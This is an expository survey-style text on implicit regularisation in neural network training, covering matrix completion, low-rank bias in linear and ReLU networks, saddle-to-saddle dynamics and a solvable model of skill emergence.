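A network with more weights than it needs to fit the data usually has many global minima, which give different predictions on new data, so it matters which one training reaches. Linear networks that start from small weights tend to reach low-rank solutions, even though the loss does not favor low rank. ReLU networks do so only in some settings.

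### Matrix completion as a test case

Theorists usually study this question using matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from a few known ones. The known entries are the training data, and the error on the missing entries is the test error. The known entries don't determine the missing ones without some assumption about the matrix, usually that it has low rank. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 5 has only 975 degrees of freedom.

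A two-layer linear network represents the matrix as a product W = W_2 W_1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the known entries. The hidden layer is as wide as the matrix, so the product can have any rank. If a one-layer model trains the entries of W directly, starting from zero, the missing entries stay at zero because their gradients are always zero. In the two-layer network, each weight affects a whole row or column of W, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing ones.

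### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Statisticians often fill in a matrix's missing entries by choosing the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit the known entries. With enough known entries, this recovers a low-rank matrix exactly.

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) found that gradient descent gives similar results without explicit regularization. They wrote the unknown matrix as X = U U^T, which makes it symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and trained U on measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries of X. A measurement can be a single known entry or a training example for a quadratic network, whose output x^T M x is a weighted sum of the entries of M.

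One experiment used 300 measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent with small starting weights and small steps came close to recovering the matrix, and the nuclear norm of its solution was close to the minimum. With only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, the solution still had a low nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

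They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Such matrices are all diagonal in one shared set of directions, so each eigenvalue of X grows separately. Suppose X has two eigenvalues, x_1 and x_2, and the only measurement is 2x_1 + x_2 = 2. Both eigenvalues start at 0.000001, and x_1 grows at twice the relative speed of x_2 because its coefficient is twice as large. When x_2 has grown 1,000-fold, to 0.001, x_1 has grown a million-fold, to 1, and the measurement fits. Training ends near (1, 0), which has nuclear norm 1, rather than near (0, 2), which has nuclear norm 2. Measurements that reveal single entries generally do not commute, so the proof does not cover most matrix completion problems.

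### How singular values grow at each depth

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, doubted the conjecture because adding layers changed the solutions that training found. They completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using products of two, three and four matrices, and the deeper products were much more accurate when few entries were known. The proof for commuting measurements gives the solution with the smallest nuclear norm at any depth, so it cannot explain the difference.

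A second experiment compared the trained matrices with the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The two agreed when many entries were known. When few entries were known, the trained matrices had a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of rank in which very small singular values hardly count.

Arora and colleagues explained this with an equation for the singular values. For balanced weights and L layers, Cohen and Razin derive

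dW/dt = −Σ_j (W W^T)^((j−1)/L) G (W^T W)^((L−j)/L),

where j runs from 1 to L and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Take one singular value σ with output direction u and input direction v, so that σ = u^T W v. As u and v always have length 1, their rotation does not affect σ, and its speed is u^T (dW/dt) v. Multiplying by u^T and v turns the matrix powers into powers of σ. In every term the exponents are 2(j−1)/L and 2(L−j)/L, which add up to 2 − 2/L, so the L terms are equal and

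dσ/dt = L σ^(2 − 2/L) (−u^T G v).

The last factor is the rate at which the loss falls as σ grows. If this factor is the same for a singular value of 1 and one of 0.01, both grow equally fast in a one-layer model. The larger one grows 100 times faster with two layers, about 460 times faster with three, and 1,000 times faster with four. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares this effect to momentum. The equation also holds when only some entries are known, and the logistic curve for a single mode is a special case of it. As with the modes described earlier, the singular values rise one after another, and training can fit the data before most of them have grown.

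### When low rank and low norm disagree

When many entries of a matrix are known, the completion with the lowest rank usually also has the smallest nuclear norm, so experiments cannot show which of the two training favors. These completions differ for the matrix with rows (w, 1) and (1, 0.01), where w is missing. Setting w = 0.01 gives the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2, with singular values 1.01 and 0.99, so the rank is 2. Setting w = 100 makes the first row 100 times the second, so the rank is 1, but the nuclear norm is 100.01.

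Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that training often ends far from the smallest norm in problems like this one. Their proof uses the determinant, which is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. The exponent 2 − 2/L is at least 1 when L is at least 2, so a shrinking singular value slows down too much to reach zero in finite time, and the determinant never changes sign. If the determinant starts positive and training fits the three known entries, its final value, 0.01w − 1, cannot be negative, so w is at least 100. A random start has a positive determinant half of the time, because flipping the signs in one row flips the sign of the determinant. Shrinking the starting weights does not change these odds.

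In Razin and Cohen's main example, the known entries are 1, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0.01. Every exact solution then has a determinant of −1, so training that starts with a positive determinant can approach a perfect fit but never reach it. With both off-diagonal entries at 1, keeping the determinant positive requires the unknown entry w to be above 100 when the last entry is 0.01, and above 10,000 when it is 0.0001. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, while its effective rank falls towards 1. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two-layer networks whose initial product is a small multiple of the identity matrix, and saw the same behaviour in experiments with more layers and random initial weights. The effect was much stronger with three layers than with two.

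These examples do not settle the original conjecture, which concerns symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Such a matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so w must be at least 100. Its nuclear norm is the sum of its diagonal entries, so w = 100 gives both the lowest rank and the smallest norm.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) refutes the conjecture in that form too, using a four-by-four example. The known entries are 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100 both in row 1, column 4 and in row 2, column 3, along with their mirror images across the diagonal.

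| Completion | Rows | Rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (100, 1, 1, 100), (1, 100, 100, 1), (1, 100, 100, 1), (100, 1, 1, 100) | 2 | 400 |
| Lowest rank | (1, 100, 1, 100), (100, 10000, 100, 10000), (1, 100, 1, 100), (100, 10000, 100, 10000) | 1 | 20,002 |

Because the entry in row 1, column 4 is 100, the first and fourth diagonal entries must have a product of at least 10,000, and therefore a sum of at least 200. The same is true of the second and third, so no completion has a norm below 400. Li and colleagues proved that as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow converges to the rank-1 matrix, although that matrix's norm is 50 times larger.

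### Building up rank one step at a time

In place of the conjecture, Li and colleagues proposed that gradient flow from tiny weights follows a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. It starts with a single column in U, so the matrix has rank 1, and trains that column until the gradient vanishes. If no matrix of higher rank would lower the loss, the procedure stops. Otherwise it adds a tiny second column in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, trains both columns together, and repeats.

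Gradient flow behaves like this because the loss is almost linear in the matrix near zero. U then approximately follows dU/dt = Q U, where Q is minus the gradient of the loss at zero. The component of U along each eigenvector of Q grows exponentially at a rate set by the eigenvalue, so the fastest-growing component comes to dominate and the matrix is nearly rank 1. If the matrix reaches a saddle, where the gradient vanishes but the data do not yet fit, the same thing happens again around that point. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow matches the greedy procedure in the first phase if Q has a single largest eigenvalue, and in later phases under further assumptions. In an experiment with a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 and 30 per cent of its entries known, gradient descent followed the greedy procedure's path more closely as the starting weights shrank.

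The procedure is a heuristic and does not always find the lowest possible rank. If the first column gets stuck at a poor fit, the procedure moves on to rank 2 even if another rank-1 matrix fits perfectly. The quadratic network in the earlier section has the same form, M = W W^T, so this account also covers quadratic networks whose outgoing weights are fixed, positive and equal.

How small the starting weights must be depends on the problem. In the four-by-four example, the two largest eigenvalues of Q are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the two directions grow at almost the same speed. If they start equal, the first is ten times as strong as the second when it reaches 1 only if both start at about 10^−100 or smaller. The counterexample therefore concerns the limit of ever-smaller starting weights more than practical training. Replacing the 100s with 2s gives norms of 8 and 10 instead of 400 and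 20,002, and a starting value of about 0.003 is enough.

Adding layers makes it much easier for training to learn strong modes before weak ones. Suppose two modes of strengths 3 and 2 start at 0.000001. Ignoring the slowdown near the targets, when the stronger mode reaches 1, the weaker one has reached 0.01 in a two-layer network but only 0.000025 in a three-layer network. Li and colleagues conclude that deeper products should show the low-rank tendency at practical starting sizes. For these products, however, they proved the match with the greedy procedure only for the early part of training.

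In experiments, Razin and Cohen also found a tendency towards low rank in tensor factorisation, which extends the matrix problem to arrays with more than two dimensions. Tensor factorisation corresponds to a nonlinear network that multiplies hidden values together.

### Rank-one layers in classifiers

In classification, training with the logistic loss pushes linear networks toward rank 1 because the weights keep growing. The loss approaches zero as the correct class's score rises but never reaches it, so larger weights keep lowering the loss even after the network classifies every example correctly. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2019 that if a linear network has one output and a linear function can separate the two classes, each weight matrix divided by its norm approaches a rank-1 matrix.

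The conservation law explains why. The last layer of a network with one output is a single row of weights, so W_2^T W_2 has rank 1. W_1 W_1^T differs from it only by a matrix that stays constant during training. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible by comparison, so W_1 also becomes approximately rank 1. The same argument applies to each earlier layer.

Here the low rank is a property of the separate layers. A linear network with one output computes w·x for some vector w, whatever the rank of its layers, so rank does not determine which w training finds. Ji and Telgarsky showed that the direction of w approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, cite negative results from 2020 on extending the rank-one theorem to networks with several outputs.

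### ReLU networks need not minimise rank

Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 that no penalty on the weights describes which solution gradient flow reaches when a single ReLU unit is trained on squared error. Any function of the weights that gradient flow minimizes among all perfect fits, for every dataset and starting point, must be trivial, such as a constant, which does not distinguish between solutions.

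Rank might still matter in larger networks, because a network with one hidden unit has no rank to reduce and because a rule could hold for most datasets but not all. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) tests this on f(x) = W_2 max(0, W_1 x) with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the smallest network in which both weight matrices can have rank 2. The training set has two examples, whose inputs and targets all have length 1, and the two targets are not parallel.

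A linear network can fit such targets only with a matrix of rank 2. The ReLU network can fit them with a W_1 of rank 1, by giving its two units opposite weight vectors so that each is active for only one of the inputs. Timor and colleagues proved that this solution exists whenever the two inputs point in different directions. But they also proved that if the angle between the inputs is more than 90 and less than 180 degrees, gradient flow from small weights never converges to a rank-1 solution, so W_1 has rank 2 if training reaches zero loss. The starting weights do not have to be tiny. For inputs 120 degrees apart, the result holds if each unit's incoming weights have a length below 0.43 and its outgoing weights a length below 0.5.

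A unit that is active only at the first input, x_1, has a gradient along x_1, so from a small start its weight vector ends up pointing roughly along x_1. Likewise, the weight vector of the other unit, which is active only at x_2, ends up pointing roughly along x_2. Because the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, neither unit becomes active at the other's input as it grows. But the inputs are not opposite, so the two weight vectors are not opposite either, and W_1 has rank 2.

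W_1 does not come close to rank 1 either. For inputs 120 degrees apart, another theorem gives a probability of at least 22 per cent that the two weight vectors end up between 60 and 150 degrees apart, with lengths between 0.87 and 1.42.

Timor and colleagues also ran the experiment. They rescaled the inputs (1, 0.99) and (−1, 0.99) to length 1, which puts them about 90.6 degrees apart, and used the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors started with length 0.0001, and training took three million steps. Of 288 runs, 79 converged to a loss near zero, and in all 79 the weight matrices had rank 2 and were not close to rank 1. Many of the other runs could never have succeeded, because a perfect fit needs both units and about a quarter of random weight vectors are inactive at both inputs and so never move.

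These theorems cover only a tiny network and two data points. They show that ReLU networks do not always minimise rank, but low rank could still be typical of larger networks.

### Where ReLU networks do have low rank

Timor and colleagues found a tendency toward low-rank weight matrices in deep networks with small weights. Suppose a ReLU network with k layers fits the data, and the squared weights in each layer add up to at most B². Consider a deeper network, with K layers, that fits the same data with the smallest possible total of squared weights. For each of its layers, take the ratio of the largest singular value to the square root of the layer's sum of squared weights. This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and smaller otherwise. Its average over all layers is at least (1/B)^(k/K). With B = 10 and k = 2, the bound is 0.32 for 4 layers, 0.79 for 20 and 0.95 for 100.

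In the proof, the deeper network could copy the shallow one and pass its output through extra layers of a single unit, spreading the total scaling over all its layers. Each layer of the best network therefore has size at most B^(k/K), which approaches 1 as K grows. But to turn an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1, the largest singular values of the layers must average at least 1. The other singular values must therefore be small when K is large.

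This theorem is about the network with the smallest weights that fits the data, and nobody has shown that gradient flow on squared error finds it. Weight decay pushes training toward smaller weights. The theorem comes closer to describing training with the logistic loss, because gradient flow that drives this loss to zero converges in direction to a stationary point of a similar minimum-weight problem. However, the theorem requires the best solution to that problem, and a stationary point need not be the best. The bound is also weaker for the logistic loss, with an average ratio of at least roughly 0.71 for very deep networks.

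Le and Jegelka studied ReLU networks that end in several linear layers. They proved that if the weights of these final layers keep growing and no weight changes sign after some point in training, the fully connected layers among them approach rank 1 and align with each other. The proof uses the argument for linear classifiers, working backwards from the single output. It stops at the first ReLU layer it reaches, because the matrix form of the conservation law holds there only among units that are active on the same training examples.

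Linear layers in front of a ReLU layer have a different effect, which Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025) worked out for training with weight decay in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*. Replacing the ReLU layer's weight matrix W with a product of P matrices does not change which functions the network can compute. But it changes the weight-decay penalty on W from the sum of its squared singular values to a multiple of the sum of σ^(2/P) over its singular values σ. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 and another with 1 and 1, the sums are 4 and 2 when P = 1, 2 and 2 when P = 2, and 1.59 and 2 when P = 3, so the first matrix has the smaller penalty only in the last case. Extra linear layers therefore favour networks whose output varies in only a few input directions.

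With enough linear layers, the lowest-cost perfect fit varies significantly in only one direction, even if the true function varies in more. Parkinson and colleagues give an example with 32 data points from the function max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2), which varies in two directions. In an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, this function has a cost of 2, while a function that fits the same points but varies in one direction has a cost of about 287. In their experiments with ordinary training and three to nine layers, the networks never used too few directions and often used too many. When the data had a little noise and the depth was well chosen, the networks almost always used the right number, and the extra layers improved predictions on new data.

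### Does the starting size matter in ordinary training?

Unlike gradient flow, practical training takes finite steps, uses small random batches and usually includes weight decay. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the size of the starting weights affects the final accuracy of image classifiers. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with the starting weights multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 2.5.

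| Training method, batches of 128 images | Gap between best and worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, small steps | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| Gradient descent with a standard, well-tuned recipe | 0.0 points |

Plain gradient descent on random batches, with small steps, reached 85.0 per cent test accuracy when it started from the smallest weights and 58.6 per cent when it started from the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of its training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the gap. A well-tuned recipe with steps 100 times larger, plus momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, reached 94.2 per cent.

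Das and colleagues attribute the difference to how much regularisation builds up over training. The effect of random batches accumulates with the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size, and the effect of weight decay with its strength times the sum of the step sizes. Training with small steps and no weight decay resembles gradient flow, the setting of the theory, and the starting weights keep their influence. Under the recipes that give the best accuracy, the size of the starting weights makes little difference. The experiments measured accuracy and the size of the weights but not rank, so they don't show whether the low-rank tendency also disappears.

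Weight decay can produce low rank by itself, but it may lead to a different solution. For a two-layer linear network, the nuclear norm of W is the smallest value of half the total squared weights among all pairs of matrices with product W. Weight decay in matrix factorisation therefore amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty. In the four-by-four example, a theorem by Li and colleagues implies that with any amount of weight decay, gradient flow from random weights ends at the global minimum of the penalised loss. If the penalty is weak, this minimum is close to the matrix with rank 2 and norm 400, so training ends near that matrix even if the starting weights are so small that it first passes near the matrix of rank 1.

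## Do networks learn simple patterns first, and for the same reason?

Linear, quadratic and ReLU networks that start from small weights often learn a simple solution first and then make it more complex in steps. Their loss curves look alike, with plateaus between sudden drops, but the causes differ. In a linear network the data determine what grows first, while in a quadratic network this depends mainly on the random starting weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe both cases in one framework that also covers convolutional networks and attention. They count a solution as simple if a network with few hidden units could compute it.

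### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Suppose a network with one hidden layer is too narrow to fit the data and has reached a point where its gradient is zero. If φ(0) = 0 and we add a hidden unit whose weights are all zero, the new unit outputs zero, so the network computes the same function as before. The new unit's gradients are zero too, because the gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to its output, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight. The wider network is therefore stuck where the narrow one was, although it could fit the data better.

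Another construction, which works for every activation function, copies an existing unit and splits its outgoing weight between the original and the copy, for example 30 per cent and 70 per cent. Fukumizu and Amari found both constructions in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues added more. In a ReLU network, the copy's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the original's. In a linear network, the new unit can be a weighted mixture of all the others.

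In a linear network, such a point is a saddle whenever a better solution exists, because linear networks have no bad local minima. In other networks it is a saddle under mild conditions, but it can be a local minimum when those conditions fail.

Some relationships between units also persist throughout training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A unit with all-zero weights stays at zero. In a ReLU network, if one unit's weights are a positive multiple of another's, they remain so. The same is true in a linear network if one unit's weights are a weighted sum of the other units' weights. A network with 100 units can therefore behave like a network with one or two.

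Training can then proceed in stages, a pattern theorists call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The weights start near a saddle at zero. As they grow, most of the relationships above hold approximately, and the network acts like one with a single hidden unit. It approaches the best solution that one unit can reach, and the loss levels off. If that solution doesn't fit the data, it is usually another saddle. Some small deviation then grows, the network starts to act as if it had two units, and the loss drops again.

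What "simple" means depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Unit | Simpler solutions have |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | hidden unit | lower rank |
| ReLU network | hidden unit | fewer kinks |
| Convolutional network | kernel, a small filter that slides over the input | fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | attention head | fewer heads |

A ReLU unit bends the network's output where its input w·x is zero, and units with proportional incoming weights bend it in the same place. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units on two points, (1, 0.5) with target 1 and (−1, 2) with target −1. On the middle plateau, the weights that had grown all pointed in one direction, and by the end of training they pointed in two.

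The theorems about saddles and persistent relationships hold for networks of any depth, but proving that training follows this route is harder. Mathematicians have proved this for all of training only in diagonal linear networks, in the limit of tiny starting weights, and in fully connected linear networks with whitened inputs and aligned starting weights. For other architectures, Zhang and colleagues rely on approximate arguments and simulations.

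### Linear networks: one direction grows in every unit

While the weights of a two-layer linear network are tiny, each hidden unit's component along a mode of strength s grows like e^(st), which is the early part of the logistic curve. If the weights start at size ε, then when the components along the strongest mode reach about 1, those along the next mode are only about ε^(1 − s_2/s_1). For strengths of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.000001, that is 0.0001.

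All the units now point in nearly the same direction, so the network acts like a single unit. The same thing happens near the next saddle with the remaining modes, as in the greedy procedure that Li and colleagues proposed. If several modes are equally strong, they grow together and the rank rises by more than one.

### Quadratic networks: one unit outgrows the rest

A squaring unit with incoming weights u and a trainable outgoing weight v computes v(u·x)². Near zero, its weights follow

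dv/dt = u^T S u and du/dt = 2v S u,

where S is the average of y x x^T over the data. Suppose u lies along an eigenvector of S with a positive eigenvalue s, and let u also stand for its length. Then dv/dt = s u² and du/dt = 2s v u, which means that u² − 2v² never changes. If this difference is zero and v is positive, u² equals 2v² and

dv/dt = 2s v².

Measuring time in units of 1/(2s) leaves dv/dt = v². To solve it, note that 1/v then falls at the constant rate 1, so

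v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

This formula goes to infinity at t = 1/v(0), but in a real network the growth slows down once the error shrinks. Before then, a small initial lead becomes much larger. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second has reached only 1/(125 − 99), or about 0.04. If both start ten times smaller, the second is at 0.004 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the ratio between them would stay the same, and the second would be at 0.8 in both cases.

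Zhang and colleagues extend this argument to units whose weights point in arbitrary directions. If S has both positive and negative eigenvalues, then when one unit becomes large, all the others are still about as small as they began, so the network acts like a network with one unit. It ends up with sparse weights, meaning a few large units and many negligible ones, whereas a linear network ends up with low-rank weights spread over all its units. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues call the linear case data-induced and the quadratic case initialisation-induced.

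The activation function alone does not determine which kind occurs. In the quadratic networks that Ben Arous and colleagues studied, the outgoing weights are fixed, so du/dt = 2v S u is linear in u. The strongest direction therefore grows first in every unit, as in a linear network.

Linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax step, belongs with the quadratic networks because each head multiplies its key and query weights, the two sets that select what it attends to. For activations with higher powers, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that one unit's lead over the rest is at least as strong as in quadratic networks, and a simulation with cubic units was consistent with this.

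### Testing the difference

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations with three modes:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units or heads | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| Equally strong modes | only the first plateau remains | shorter plateaus, but they remain |

Extra units do not change which direction is strongest, so they hardly affect a linear network. Extra heads make it more likely that the two largest starting values are close together, which reduces the leading head's advantage. When the modes are equally strong, a linear network loses its only source of delay between directions, but the heads still start from different values.

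Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus because training passes farther from the saddles. With intermediate starting weights, the plateaus fade but the network still learns roughly in order of complexity.

Small weights are not strictly necessary, however. Zhang and colleagues also started a linear network from large weights of nearly low rank. The loss fell exponentially at first, and plateaus appeared only later. When the starting rank exactly matched the rank the task required, the loss fell quickly with no plateau, although the network still learned features. A smooth, exponential loss curve therefore doesn't prove that training was lazy.

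They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. In both, the loss dropped twice, and each drop coincided with the growth of one singular value in the first weight matrix. The plateau between the drops was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. In the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5.

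The spectral method described earlier does not produce this gradual increase in rank. *To Use or not to Use Muon* presents this as a possible drawback, since learning simple patterns first can work like a curriculum.

### Why tanh networks can leave the path

A tanh network with tiny weights initially behaves like a linear one, so its units' incoming weights line up in a single direction. This alignment would make all the units of a linear network act as one from then on, but tanh units behave differently because doubling a unit's incoming weights does not double its output. For example, tanh(2) is 0.96, while 2 tanh(1) is 1.52. Units with proportional weights therefore receive gradients that are not proportional, and their weights stop pointing in the same direction.

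Zhang and colleagues trained 50 tanh units on the target tanh(x_1) + tanh(2x_2). The weights were nearly rank 1 just after the loss first dropped, as the linear model predicts, but the theory could not predict what came next. They conclude that tanh networks probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general. Staged learning can still occur, as it did in the tanh simulation by Saxe and colleagues. With the activation z tanh(z), which behaves like z² near zero, one unit grew first and another followed after a plateau, as in a quadratic network.

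Linear networks are a good model of the first escape from zero, even for deep nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved this in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* for smooth activations with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. Their proof depends on the quantity zφ'(z) − φ(z), which determines how fast the balance between neighbouring layers changes. It is zero for linear and ReLU units. For tanh it is about −2z³/3, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the layers stay almost balanced until the network has left the saddle.

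The escape time depends on how many layers start small. If the first r layers have weights of size ε and the rest have weights of ordinary size, the time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the time by about 1.5 with two small layers, by 10 with three, and by 100 with four. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor.

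Rawal and DeWeese also found that a network with one output picks up the features of its target together during this escape, rather than one at a time. For example, if the inputs are independent and normally distributed and the target is tanh(x_1) + 2 tanh(x_2), the network's output grows in proportion to x_1 + 2x_2. A linear network with one output behaves the same way, because it needs only a single unit. The result requires the target to be correlated with at least one input, which rules out even functions such as x_1².

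### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no linear approximation there. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, instead used homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the L-th power of that number. When the weights are near zero, they therefore turn towards a particular direction and then grow along it. There can be many such escape directions, each with its own speed, and the paper analyses the fastest.

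In a linear network, every layer has rank 1 in the fastest escape direction. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues proved this only approximately, and only for the later layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor that grows at least like ℓ^(1/4), so the guaranteed factor doubles only when ℓ increases 16-fold. The ReLUs also have less and less effect in later layers, because almost all of their inputs there are positive.

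The early layers can have a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1, and considered a ReLU network with three weight matrices. The fastest escape direction with only rank-1 matrices has a speed of 0.414, but a direction whose first matrix has rank 2 reaches 0.5. In experiments that followed only the direction of the weights, wider networks found the faster escape direction more often. A linear network would learn nothing from these points, because their targets have no correlation with either coordinate.

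Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits and saw two saddles. After the first, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second singular value emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct than in a four-layer network.

The theory covers only the first escape. For the rest of training, Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that a different kind of rank, the bottleneck rank, increases step by step. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number of values to which the input can be reduced, possibly nonlinearly, while still determining the output. It is also unproven that gradient descent finds the fastest escape direction. Finding it is computationally hard in the worst case even with one hidden layer, so some datasets might require an enormous number of units.

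### A model of sudden skill gains

Large language models sometimes seem to acquire an ability abruptly as they grow or train for longer, which researchers call emergence. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a small version of this using multitask sparse parity. Each input has 32 random bits and a label that names one of five skills. Each skill has its own three relevant bits, and the correct answer is positive if an even number of them are 1 and negative otherwise. The frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^1.6, so some skills are much more common than others.

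No single input is correlated with the answer, so a linear network on the raw inputs cannot learn anything. Nam and colleagues instead used the model

f(x) = a_1 b_1 g_1(x) + a_2 b_2 g_2(x) + ...,

where g_k(x) is the correct parity (1 or −1) if the label names skill k, and 0 otherwise. This is a diagonal linear network whose inputs are the finished skills. Each product a_k b_k follows the logistic curve at a speed proportional to the frequency of its skill. The second skill should therefore appear about three times as late as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as late.

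They compared the model with a ReLU network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The ReLU network learned more slowly, so they trained it on one skill alone and found that dividing the model's speed by 22 made the two agree. With this one constant, the model predicted when the network would learn each of the five skills. The network took longer to perfect a skill than the model did, because several hidden units contribute to each skill and grow at different speeds.

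The same approach works for data and network size, with new constants of about 800 examples and four hidden units per skill. A small transformer also learned the skills at times that followed the predicted power law.

The model also explains how abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose there are very many skills, and skill k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). After training for time T, the network has learned the skills up to some k proportional to T^(1/(α+1)). The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining skills, which is proportional to 1/k^α and therefore to 1/T^(α/(α+1)). For α = 0.6, the loss falls as T^(−0.375).

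Nam and colleagues build the skill functions g_k into the model, so it doesn't have to learn them, which is the hardest part of the task. The ReLU network has to discover which three of the 32 bits matter for each skill, out of 4,960 possible triples. The factor of 22 accounts for this search, but the model cannot predict that number. The skills in the model also never interact. When a skill has few examples, the real network needs more of them than the model predicts, and Nam and colleagues speculate that the network treats those examples as noise among the more common skills.

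*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that finding a parity can take a much larger network than computing it. Once the relevant bits are known, a handful of units is enough, however many input bits there are. To find three relevant bits from noisy gradients, an idealised learner must start with hidden units whose outputs vary in many independent ways. At a fixed noise level, the number of independent ways needed grows roughly with the square of the number of input bits. More precise gradients reduce the number needed.

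In their 2025 position paper, Nam and colleagues argue that the model works anyway because the skills differ so much in frequency that the network learns them at different times, so each can be treated as a separate problem. On this account, the feedback between layers explains when the network learns each skill relative to the others, but not how it finds them.

### Simple in other senses

Large networks also learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched that of another class. A person can still recognise an edited dog as a dog. But between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, image classifiers tended to assign the edited images to the other class, most often at around step 512. Later in training they relied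 on more complicated relationships between pixels.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models by testing them on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. The models first got better at predicting this text and then worse. Late in training they improved again, because they had learned to infer the text's statistics from the text itself.

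Belrose and colleagues explain the order by expanding the loss in terms of the data's averages, correlations and higher-order statistics, and arguing that the lower-order terms generally matter first. Their experiments support the idea that networks learn simple patterns first, but they do not test the account by Zhang and colleagues, because their argument does not involve saddles or effective width. Lazy networks also learn some patterns faster than others, but their loss falls smoothly and they visit no saddles.

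## Do lessons about initialisation, depth and step size carry over?

Linear networks train quickly at any depth if they start from orthogonal weight matrices. The same is true of tanh networks, but of ReLU networks only if their starting weights make them behave linearly. Extra layers change how fast a network trains, and ReLU layers also change what it can compute. Training with large steps tends to reach flatter solutions even in the two-weight network, but this model does not show how sharpness evolves in practical networks.

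### Why random matrices distort signals

In a deep linear network, backpropagation multiplies errors by the transposes of the weight matrices. If the product of these matrices shrinks some direction to almost nothing, errors along that direction hardly reach the early layers.

A common way to start training is to draw every weight of an N-by-N matrix independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/N. On average, such a matrix preserves the squared length of a vector, but it stretches some directions by a factor of up to about 2 and shrinks others almost to zero. These factors compound over many layers. As a simplified example, suppose each layer multiplies the squared length along a direction by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier stays at 1 after any number of layers, but in a deep network a few huge values keep it there. After 100 layers, the squared length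 along a direction with 50 of each factor has shrunk to 0.0000006 of its original value, while along a rare direction with 70 stretches and 30 shrinks it has grown about 2,000-fold.

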